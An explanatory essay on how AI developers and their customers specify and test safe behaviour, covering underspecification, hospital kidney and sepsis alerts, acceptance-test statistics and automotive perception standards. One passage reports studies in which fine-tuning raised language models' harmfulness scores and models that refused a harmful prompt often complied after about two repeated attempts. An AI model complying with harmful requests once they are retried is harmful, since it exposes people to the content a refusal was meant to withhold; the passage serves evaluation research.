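# How AI developers and their customers specify and test safe behaviour together

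## Why safe behaviour has to be specified by two parties, and why learned components make it hard

Usually one organisation, the developer, builds an AI model or the system around it, and another, the deployer, uses the system in its own work. The deployer is the developer's customer, for instance a hospital, car maker, retailer or army. Before the deployer can rely on the system, somebody has to decide what it must and must never do, and check that it behaves accordingly. Neither organisation can do this alone, because each has only part of the knowledge needed.

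Suppose a hospital buys software that warns its staff when a patient's kidneys are about to fail. Doctors diagnose this condition, acute kidney injury, by comparing the current blood level of creatinine, a waste product, with earlier levels. The developer knows whose records it trained the software on, how it measured accuracy, which groups of patients the software handled badly, and when the next version is due. It does not know what time this hospital's wards draw blood, how many alarms one nurse can answer on a night shift, or what a doctor here does when an alarm comes. The hospital's staff know those things, often without having written them down, but they know almost nothing of what the developer knows.

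Even a simple safety question can require both the developer and the hospital to answer it. The software gives each patient a risk score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer patients but raises more false alarms. The developer can calculate this trade-off from its data. The hospital must decide whether a ward can tolerate ten false alarms for each true one, and the answer probably differs between intensive care and a maternity ward.

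### Requirements, construction, acceptance test

Engineering customers have long bought systems they cannot build themselves by writing requirements, having a supplier build to them, and paying only if the result passes an acceptance test. This procedure depends on the specification, a statement of what a system must and must not do that is precise enough to test against. A pump's specification gives its flow, pressure and service life. The specification for a payroll program gives the tax rules, so a tester can work out by hand what the program should print for any employee.

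Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines verification as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). Suppose the hospital's contract requires the kidney software to detect 55 per cent of episodes up to 48 hours ahead, on an agreed set of past records. Verification then means calculating whether the software meets that requirement. The software could pass and still be useless if most of its warnings concerned patients whom the doctors were already treating, and only validation would reveal that.

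Large projects tie these checks to the stages of design. In the V-model, named for the shape of its diagram, each design stage on the way down from system to component has a matching test on the way back up. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) examined how the model could be used for software with learned components. It recommends documents at the system, subsystem and component levels, each written in terms that every role understands and approved by an owner. This is sensible advice about dividing the work, but it leaves open what the document for the learned component should contain.

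### Behaviour that comes from examples

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) mapped 248 studies of how engineers build systems with learned components and found that problems with data recur more than any others.

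Nobody can write a rule that sorts every possible patient record into "kidneys about to fail" and "kidneys fine", which is why the hospital needs a learned component. The developer instead collects records of past patients, each labelled with what happened next. These examples serve as the specification, although neither party wrote them as one, and they bring in requirements that nobody intended. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they already judged cancerous, so ink was associated with cancer in the training pictures. The classifier fitted its examples, but they were a poor specification of what a clinic wanted.

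The buyer also cannot check the product by reading it. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line and find the line that caused a wrong result, but a trained neural network consists of a long list of numbers. The large version of BERT, a language model that D'Amour and colleagues retrained for their experiments, has 340 million of them, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "ignore the time of day". Current models are much larger. Developers often keep the numbers private, but even a hospital that received them could not check them against a list of requirements. It would have to test the model by giving it cases and examining the outputs.

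This leads to a less obvious difficulty, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing and train the model on the rest. Training searches a class of possible models for one with a low expected error on that kind of data. Often, many of these models have nearly the same low error but behave differently on other kinds of data. Chance determines which of them training produces, and an acceptance test on data like the training data gives them all nearly the same score.

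An epidemiological example from D'Amour and colleagues shows how this can happen without a neural network. A standard model describes an epidemic with β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 a day with β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also with β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, and more data from those weeks would not distinguish them. But the epidemic peaks with about 23 per cent of the population infected at once if D is 5, and about 40 per cent if D is 10. D'Amour and colleagues plot pairs whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

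For their main image experiment, they trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same photographs with the same code. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values and other random choices in training. On the usual test the 50 models performed almost identically, averaging 75.9 per cent correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent, a known weakness of such models on unfamiliar input. The standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points, and a model's score on the clean images did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated ones. Pixelation produced the largest spread; with brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

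They also tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions that scored almost alike on the standard test, then altered the test records in ways that should matter little to a patient's kidneys. They shifted every entry to another time of day and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance dropped by different amounts in different versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions in clearly different numbers of cases, and mostly for different patients or at different times. Some versions had evidently come to depend more than others on when doctors order tests. That timing varies between hospitals, and the developer's test score does not show how much a version depends on it.

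Later work supports the general point, though not always with as clean a design. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to the records of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, of whom 1,146 had one. A logistic regression and a small neural network both reached an AUC of 0.84. AUC is a common summary of how well scores separate the sick from the healthy. At an alarm threshold of 2 per cent risk, the regression caught 98 per cent of the clots and missed roughly 23 patients, while the network caught 82 per cent and missed roughly 206. But the network raised about 1,200 false alarms against the regression's 3,400, so neither model is simply better. The two models differ in technique and not just in seed, and the team scored them on the same data it had used to fit them. Still, a hospital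 whose contract required only "an AUC of at least 0.84" would have had to accept either. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* describes a similar pattern, in which overall scores were stable but many patients were classified differently from one model to the next.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Deployers may fine-tune a model themselves, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each base model five times with the same data and settings but different seeds, then measured how harmful its answers were on the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, very small by current standards, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

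Differences between models trained from different random seeds may shrink as the models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of such models. The predictions of larger models became similar again late in training, while those of small models never did. Predictions converged less reliably for infrequent words than for frequent ones, which is a drawback for a deployer whose trade has its own vocabulary. D'Amour and colleagues, however, found that differences persisted in a larger image model trained on far more data. Testing this directly on today's largest models would require training each one many times, which presumably nobody will pay for.

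D'Amour and colleagues propose adding requirements until they rule out the unwanted members of F*. This may not reduce performance, since in a preliminary test a kidney model trained without any time stamps scored as well as the original on the standard test. But someone first had to know that the timing of blood tests differs between hospitals and can change, and the people who know that work for the deployer.

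### Where the work between teams breaks down

In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied how well teams share such knowledge. They interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, including data scientists, software engineers and managers, and compared the answers with the literature. Some projects involved teams from a single company, while others involved more than one organisation. One organisation hired four data scientists from another company to work on quality control for a production process. The data scientists received confidential data, and their contact with the customer was formal and distant. Another organisation built a health product for a government client and got feedback only when things went wrong.

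The earliest problems arose over requirements. In 13 of the 28 organisations, the team built a model first and a product around it later, so the model's abilities shaped the requirements. Another 13 started with the product, and their managers tended to promise what no model could deliver. One project manager wanted to claim that the system had no false positives. Model builders rarely received more than an accuracy target and some rules on data security. Only two participants from model teams had ever been given a fairness requirement, and one team could not find out which population or setting its model was intended for. Just two organisations worked out product and model requirements in parallel, so their reports of fewer problems are only suggestive.

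The most frequent complaints were about data. The model team usually did not collect or own the data, and had trouble reaching anyone who understood it. One participant got a spreadsheet of 50 rows from which to build a model. Another had given several labelling companies the same unclear specification and received widely differing labels, which shows the risk of relying on examples to express a requirement that nobody has defined. Customers tended to provide one snapshot of data and assume that nothing more was needed. Written agreements on the quality and quantity of data were rare, which surprised the researchers, since contracts for ordinary software components usually have them.

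Teams often discovered only at integration what they had left unsettled about requirements and data. In one organisation, the product team and the model team had assumed different inputs and noticed only at a late stage. People also misunderstood each other when they discussed "performance", because data scientists meant accuracy and software engineers meant response time. Model teams commonly thought their responsibility ended with an accurate model. In several organisations, the product team had not planned to test the whole system either, so nobody tested it except incidentally. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (automatic records of how the system behaves in use).

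Nahar and colleagues interviewed no clients, so their findings about customers come from the people who built systems for them. A deployer might well describe some of these events differently.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the earlier findings. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) reports that its international survey of practitioners validates and extends them. In *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at one semiconductor company and listed 16 recurring difficulties, the most critical being unclear roles and responsibilities. Physicists and process engineers there set the limits within which a model had to work, and teams treated deployment as a negotiation that continued through development, validation and gradual rollout. They had no single handover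 at which they could use an acceptance test to decide whether to accept the model.

Many firms now build products on a language model that they rent from a developer through an online interface, which puts them between the developer and the final user. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, most of them in this position, held between February and May 2025. Their teams could collect plenty of test results and still not know what to repair, because they could not tell whether a wrong answer came from the prompt (the instructions that the firm writes for the model), the retrieval step that looks up documents, or the model itself. The paper also cites a study of teams at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms. If a well-equipped company struggles,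 a hospital's IT department is unlikely to do better without help. To narrow the gap between developer and customer, some AI laboratories now send forward-deployed engineers, their own staff who work inside the customer's organisation.

### How much a clean trial can prove

If nobody can read a component's behaviour off its design, the two parties have to observe it. One instrument is the eval, a repeatable test that scores a model's or agent's output against stated criteria. Another is shadow mode, which in medicine also goes by the name of silent trial: the hospital runs the software on live patients and records its output without showing it to anyone or acting on it. Shadow mode is a start on field validation, which means checking, under real conditions of use, that a system does what its users need and does no unacceptable harm. It is only a start because a silent alarm cannot reveal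 what nurses do when they hear one. The parties may then assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (For cars, the statement of use includes an operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather and traffic in which the system has to work.)

A little arithmetic shows how strong such evidence can be at best. Let the software fail in a fraction p of cases, independently of one another. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible after such a run, with 5 per cent as the conventional limit of plausibility, solves

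(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 test cases without a failure, the hospital can claim only that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it treats 50,000 patients a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 50 failures a year. To claim a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need 300,000 cases without a failure. If one of the 3,000 cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.16 per cent.

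The hospital also has to count the right cases. If one patient in fifty develops kidney injury, then 3,000 patients include only about 60 whom the software could miss. Even if the software catches all 60, the hospital can only bound the miss rate at about 5 per cent, a much weaker result than a test on 3,000 patients suggests.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that conditions stay as they were during the trial, and that the model doesn't change. All three assumptions tend to fail in real use.

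Independence is the first assumption to fail. The kidney model in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments produced a new score every six hours. If each patient stays three days and contributes 12 scores, 3,000 scores come from 250 patients. If the scores for one patient tend to be right or wrong together, the effective sample size is closer to 250 and the bound is closer to 1.2 per cent.

Language models are also harder to test because the same prompt can produce different answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often models changed between refusing and complying when sent the same harmful prompts repeatedly. The mean flip rate was 19.4 per cent at temperature 1.0, a setting that makes word choice fairly random, and 7.8 per cent at temperature 0. Among prompts that a model complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts before it complied was two. Refusing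 every request on a list once is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse any particular one again. The 3/n bound also does not apply to a user who keeps trying until something works, because it assumes that cases are drawn at random.

Conditions also change, often unannounced. Nahar and colleagues heard of data sources whose format, distribution or meaning changed overnight because another team had altered them. A hospital might move its morning blood round by three hours because of staffing, without considering the alarm software. With the kidney models above, that could change which patients trigger an alarm, and most of the organisations in the interview study collected no telemetry from which they could notice the change.

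The model changes too. Most of the projects that Nahar and colleagues studied needed regular retraining, and developers replace rented language models on their own schedule. A retrained model may have the same test score as the old one, but because of underspecification it can be a different member of F*, with different failures, so strictly n goes back to zero. The hospital can see when its wards change, and the developer knows when it has changed the model. Unless their contract requires each to tell the other, neither can know whether last year's 3,000 clean cases still count.

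## Car makers and their suppliers of driving perception

Car makers have bought safety-critical parts from other firms for decades, and the industry has detailed standards for dividing the safety work. Learned components make this division harder, especially in perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road. Perception software combines data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors many times a second into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. A planner then chooses a path, and controllers work the steering and brakes. If the list omits a pedestrian, the planner treats that part of the road as empty.

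Few car makers build all of this themselves. A supplier can sell one detector to several of them and spread the cost. The detector learns from images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, car and sign and given each box a class. The boxes and classes are called annotations. Collecting the images takes fleets of cars, and annotating them can take hundreds of people, so other firms sell both services. The developer is therefore often a chain of companies, in which an annotation firm labels images for a supplier that trains the detector. The car maker, which is the deployer here, builds the detector into a vehicle. Each buyer has to specify what it wants from its seller.

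### "Never miss a single pedestrian"

A research group in Gothenburg asked people in the Swedish car industry how they write these specifications. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. Three of the companies were international car makers, one was a supplier and one was an annotation firm. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same interviews with a focus on requirements, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

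One interviewee, an engineer working on vision systems, said customers usually sent very abstract requirements, such as "I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever". No detector can meet that requirement, and no test could show that a detector had met it. The engineer's job was to break such demands down into achievable requirements for each component. Another interviewee started from a limit of one collision with an object per billion hours and divided it among the parts of the system.

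The division was hardest at the learned component. One engineer could work out roughly how accurate perception had to be for a given function, but not how precise the annotations had to be, because that depended on how the software used them. The developers had to translate the accuracy requirement into one for annotations, and details got lost across so many translations. Some clients also set clear requirements that were impossible to meet, because nobody could achieve the specified precision with the data they sent.

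A car maker can require 10,000 images of children, but that count is a poor measure of whether the children differ enough in height, clothing, posture and surroundings. An interviewee from the annotation firm asked how to tell whether a dataset had "enough variety of children", and nobody had a measure. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), a separate study of ten interviews, found the same gap. One engineer had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

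When buyers check labels, they tend to look at whether each box fits its object to within a pixel or two. The interviewees worried more about consistency, because hundreds of annotators read the same instructions differently and put the same type of object into different classes from one image to the next. Habibullah and colleagues give the example of labelling which lane each vehicle is in. If the camera car is changing lanes, or the road has double lines, the instructions may not cover the case, and annotators improvise. They may also have a limit of perhaps 20 seconds per image.

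Inconsistent class labels could matter more than a loose box. A box that is two pixels too wide shifts a pedestrian's estimated edge only slightly. But if half the annotators label a person on a kick scooter as a pedestrian and half as a cyclist, a detector trained on their work gets contradictory examples of an object that moves faster than a walker. If the same annotators label the test images, the test score is also unreliable for people on scooters.

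Supplier secrecy made these problems harder to resolve. Suppliers regarded their development details as intellectual property, so car makers could normally see them only at joint reviews on the supplier's premises. In the ten-interview study, an engineer said a model was a black box to his team because the supplier did not want to tell them all the details. Some opacity is therefore a commercial choice, unrelated to neural networks. One car maker had responded by choosing suppliers it could talk to over those that were cheaper or had better accuracy figures. Another interviewee said that a company that has to prove due diligence in litigation cannot simply believe its supplier and needs to know what data went into the model.

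### What 25 people's votes can show

In April 2022 the Gothenburg group presented its preliminary findings at a workshop with 25 participants from industry, five of whom had also been interviewees. (Habibullah and colleagues put attendance at roughly 20.) Participants could give one vote to each problem they thought important and could vote for several. The published results are percentages, which correspond to these numbers of votes:

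| Subject | Votes cast | Most votes | Fewest votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying data | 46 | Selecting data (6), variety (5) | Storage (0), maintainability (0) |
| Specifying annotations | 31 | Consistency (5); correctness, quality and ground truth (4 each) | Pixel precision (0) |
| Working together | 46 | Tools (10), transparency (9), collaboration (7) | Crowd-sourcing (1) |

Consistency came first among the annotation problems by a single vote, so its rank means very little. Its lead over pixel precision, five votes to none, looks firmer, though five people choosing between the two by coin toss would all agree about once in 16 tries. The finding is credible because several interviewees, who worked with these labels, described how the inconsistency arises. Their accounts show that the problem existed, but not how common it was, even in Sweden. Two of the paper's seven authors also worked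 for companies in the trade.

The study also describes the industry as it was in 2022. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of automated functions that work as designed, came out only that year, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024. Researchers were still studying annotations in 2025, across more of the supply chain. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) covers a car maker, five suppliers and two specialist firms in two European countries and the UK, and *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) draws on 14 interviews at six companies. The two studies list some of the same participants, so they are hardly independent, but they suggest that firms had not settled how to specify annotations.

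Later guidance supports the Gothenburg group's advice to write data specifications in rounds. According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, engineers may have to adjust the safety requirements on an AI system during development, and even in operation, if the system cannot meet them. In a conventional project, a supplier would treat unmet requirements as a failed acceptance test. The reasons Skoglund and colleagues list for adjusting them include a lack of suitable data and poor performance in new conditions.

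### Discovering the operational design domain

If a detector cannot cope with a condition, the partners can improve the detector or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example based on BMW's work on a system for motorway traffic jams. The system operates on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day and night and in tunnels. It hands control back to the driver in rain, before roadworks or an exit, or when the jam clears.

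Heyn and colleagues found that partners in perception projects did not know the true operational design domain at the outset and discovered it together during development. A buyer would normally settle such conditions first and let the supplier build to them. A safety engineer explained that the team looks for events that make the function behave dangerously, changes the function or adds a limitation, and tests again until the remaining events are acceptable, and that the accumulated limitations form the domain.

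To collect the right images, the data team needs to know where the car will drive, but it learns those limits only by testing a detector already trained on some images. When a model did badly at night or in snow, the engineers collected more images of those conditions. Collecting more was not always enough, and one interviewee's team had to search its recordings for the few frames that contained animals. If a contract fixes both the domain and the dataset on the first day, at least one of them will therefore probably be wrong.

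The supplier and the car maker also have different reasons for wanting a wider or narrower domain. Excluding rain makes the supplier's task easier, but the car maker's customers can then use the feature less often. A narrower domain also does not always make approval easier. Werling and colleagues point out that if the safety target is to do better than human drivers, it becomes stricter when humans have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions.

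Even when the domain is written down, the car still has to notice when it leaves it. Habibullah and colleagues heard that detecting this exit was a separate difficulty. The perception system has to recognise rain or roadworks, so the learned component may have to detect when it has reached its own limits.

### Five missed frames

Suppose a supplier reports that its detector misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames, a frame being a single camera image. The car maker's braking function can bridge four missed frames, but not five in a row. At ten frames a second, five frames last half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing five given frames in a row is

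0.05⁵ = 0.0000003125,

or about 3 in 10 million. A car maker might accept that.

But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If a dark coat against a dark hedge hides a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, the detector misses every frame in 5 per cent of encounters and none in the rest. It still misses 5 per cent of frames, but the probability of five misses in a row is now 5 per cent, 160,000 times higher than if the misses were independent.

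A real detector will fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a third detector misses 80 per cent of frames in hard encounters, which make up 4 per cent of all encounters, and 1.9 per cent of frames in the rest. Its overall miss rate is again 5 per cent. Nearly all runs of five misses occur in the hard encounters, with probability 0.04 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.3 per cent. All three detectors would meet a specification of "at most 5 per cent of frames missed".

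Engineers usually add different sensors so that one can catch what another misses. An interviewee of Habibullah and colleagues described splitting the task among several algorithms and sensors until it was very unlikely that all would miss the same pedestrian. Werling and colleagues work through a case with a camera, a lidar and a radar, in which the car brakes if at least two of the three detect somebody. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The calculation allows for luck in the sample by estimating each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss, and if they miss independently the probability is

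p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

If the engineers tested only the complete car, they would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same figure. Because they know the design, they need only a hundredth of that data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which the three counts cannot confirm. The second sensor's one miss could have happened in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's two. The counts would still be 0, 1 and 2, but the car would have failed to brake once in the 1,000 encounters. The same estimating rule would then give a failure probability of 2/1002, about 180 times the estimate that assumes independence.

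Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence, then discuss common causes. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car detects the obstacle later and needs longer to stop. An analysis that treats the two effects as unrelated understates the risk. Stationary objects may also be harder to detect than moving ones for several sensors at once.

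Finding such causes takes planned experiments. The paper compares two plans for testing what affects the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle, using artificial data whose true pattern is known. The first plan changes one factor at a time, starting from a low speed, and its 100 trials show no significant effect from the other vehicle's angle. The second plan covers all 16 combinations of four factors, and its 96 trials show that the angle matters at high speed. In the artificial data, the angle has no effect at all at low speed, so even thousands of trials under the first plan would have missed its effect at high speed.

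A supplier therefore has to give the car maker results for each encounter, the lengths of the runs of misses, and the conditions in which misses cluster, as well as an average miss rate. In return, the car maker has to tell the supplier how many frames in a row the braking function can lose at each speed, which other sensors share the task, and how often the difficult conditions occur where its cars will drive. If the camera and radar come from different firms, neither supplier may ever see a joint record of failures. The car maker has to compile one from detailed data that both suppliers may regard as secret.

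### Who writes down what

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has the customer and supplier divide such work in a development interface agreement. The agreement names the people responsible for safety on each side, assigns design, analysis and testing, and lists the documents each side must hand over. It comes from an industry used to exchanging requirements, drawings and test reports, so for a learned detector the parties would also do well to list the labelling instructions, records of failures broken down by encounter, and notice of any retraining.

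ISO 26262 itself suits perception less well, because it deals with malfunctions such as a short circuit or a programming error, which engineers find and remove. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with a position error of at most 1 metre. Intensive testing will always find cases where the perception system violates this requirement although nothing has broken. The standard also takes the intended function as given, so if nobody has written that the car should slow down for potholes, driving fast over one is not a malfunction.

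ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain when every part works as designed. In the standard, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or in technical performance, and a triggering condition is a circumstance that makes the weakness dangerous. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, illustrate this with a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The weakness does no harm on a straight road, but when a slower car is ahead on a bend, the radar detects it late, the automated car brakes too late, and the two collide.

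Suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 21448 lets them treat it as an element out of context. The supplier makes assumptions about the rest of the car, develops the component to fit them, and gives the car maker a list of known insufficiencies, triggering conditions and assumptions of use. The car maker then has to show that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle.

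Conrad and Schildbach try this out on a trajectory planner for several driving functions and a class of passenger cars. Their planner solves an optimisation problem and is not learned, but it depends on perception. They assume the planner receives a complete list of relevant moving objects every 50 milliseconds, with reliable predictions of their movements over the next six seconds. They also assume that map data are always accurate and that the car has no trailer or roof rack.

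This planner's assumption that it receives a complete list is false if it is used with the detector that misses 5 per cent of frames. The planner's supplier has followed the standard by documenting the assumption, and the detector's supplier may have reported its miss rate honestly. Only the car maker has both documents and can notice that they conflict. The car maker also has to deal with the roof rack, which the owner may fit years after the sale.

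ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (one step short of a full international standard), extends the two standards to AI. Skoglund and colleagues explain that it applies to the AI system and the trained model, while ISO 26262 still governs the rest of the vehicle function and the conventional software around the model. The car maker passes safety requirements down to the AI system, and its builders report back if the system cannot meet them. According to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, developers must link every AI safety requirement to requirements on the dataset, and vice versa. They must also monitor the system in use and reapprove any modified version before it returns to the road. In principle, this supplies much of what the Swedish interviewees lacked, but requiring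 developers to set data requirements does not tell them how to measure variety among children.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, a chip maker and supplier, give the example of a car with a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The car misidentifies a similar road nearby as the motorway and offers the feature there. ISO 26262 ranks hazards by severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver can control it. This hazard gets the lowest rank, for which ordinary quality management is enough. ISO 21448 still calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not recover control.

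They derive nine requirements from this hazard for the software that detects whether the car is inside its operational design domain. For instance, the software must compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. These requirements are far easier to test than "never miss a pedestrian", though the paper offers them only as a proof of concept. One of them demands at least 99 per cent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, ten hours contain 180,000, so a 1 per cent error rate would allow 1,800 false ones. The two limits make sense together only if they apply to different units, perhaps single readings in one and whole episodes in the other. A supplier and a car maker could easily agree to this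 requirement but interpret it differently.

### Where component targets come from

Werling and colleagues at BMW have a more basic objection to ISO/PAS 8800. The specification assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are supposed to provide this breakdown, but they argue that the two standards don't do so for highly automated cars.

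The top of the calculation is reasonably clear. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out how developers choose a benchmark under ISO 21448, derive an acceptance criterion from it, and then set targets for validation. Werling and colleagues take human drivers as the benchmark. Their illustrative figures are 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of driving, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which the automated system must beat with a margin. For a hazard that arises in short, separate scenes, they calculate

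injuries per hour = scenes per hour × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability supposes that the preceding event has happened.

Suppose the car maker allows stationary obstacles in the lane to cause at most one injury per billion hours of driving. If the car meets such an obstacle once every 1,000 hours, half of all failures to brake end in a collision, and one collision in ten injures somebody, then the car may fail to brake in at most 2 of every 100,000 encounters.

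The next step sets the supplier's target, which depends on the design of the car. With a single sensor, the target is the same 2 in 100,000. With three equally good, independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, each may miss about one obstacle in 390. But if a common cause blinds two sensors together in one scene in 10,000, the car exceeds its limit fivefold, however good the sensors are otherwise. The supplier of one sensor can't work out its target because it doesn't know how the others fail.

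For driver assistance up to Level 2, where the driver must supervise constantly, engineers can mostly avoid the problem. They limit the force of the automatic steering with a simple mechanism and rely on the driver to correct errors within that limit. One lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a test fleet can demonstrate that rate. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, so safety depends much more on perception. Under the 3/n rule, showing by driving alone that severe injuries are rarer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour requires 20 million hours without one. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than two years to cover that.

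BMW uses simulation for the step that the standards leave vague. Engineers measure how each sensor's errors depend on speed, weather and other factors, including those that affect several sensors at once. They use these measurements to build a statistical model of the car and its surroundings, simulate large numbers of scenes, and compare the resulting injury rate with the limit. If the rate is too high, they use a sensitivity analysis to identify which component to improve or where to collect more data. Werling and colleagues report that this framework supported the approval of BMW's traffic-jam system, the company's first at Level 3. This is some evidence that the method works in practice, though it comes from the company and its partners and concerns a very restricted domain.

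Abbaspour and colleagues propose a loop that partly answers the objection, although they did not write it as a reply. They give each AI requirement a measurable figure, test it over many scenes, and compare the estimated remaining risk with a target such as one undesired event in a million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again. Nobody needs to know the right component target in advance. But to estimate vehicle risk from component errors, the engineers still need a model of the whole car, which a supplier can hardly build without the car maker's help.

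*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) argues that the existing solutions under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour accords with human values. The paper also says that deployers may have to meet legal obligations without access to the model's internal characteristics. A car maker can send engineers to a camera supplier for a joint review, but it may have much less leverage over an AI laboratory for which cars are a minor market.

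## Two sepsis alert systems: one bought closed, one built with the hospital

Hospitals, like car makers, buy machine-learning components from suppliers they depend on. One common type warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals get theirs from Epic Systems, which also supplies their patient-record software. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own, called Sepsis Watch, and involved its doctors and nurses from the start.

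Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to an infection that can lead to organ failure and death. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) put the number of adult hospital stays involving sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year. They also cite evidence that mortality rises by 4 per cent with each hour's delay in treatment, which is why hospitals want early warning.

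Doctors have no single standard way to diagnose sepsis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the Duke team's own case study, says that experts who reviewed the same patient records often disagreed about which patients had it. Anyone who builds or tests a sepsis model therefore has to choose a definition first.

### How many patients to check for each true case

Sensitivity is the share of septic patients who trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger one. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of patients triggering an alert who have sepsis. All three depend on the alert threshold. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen septic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

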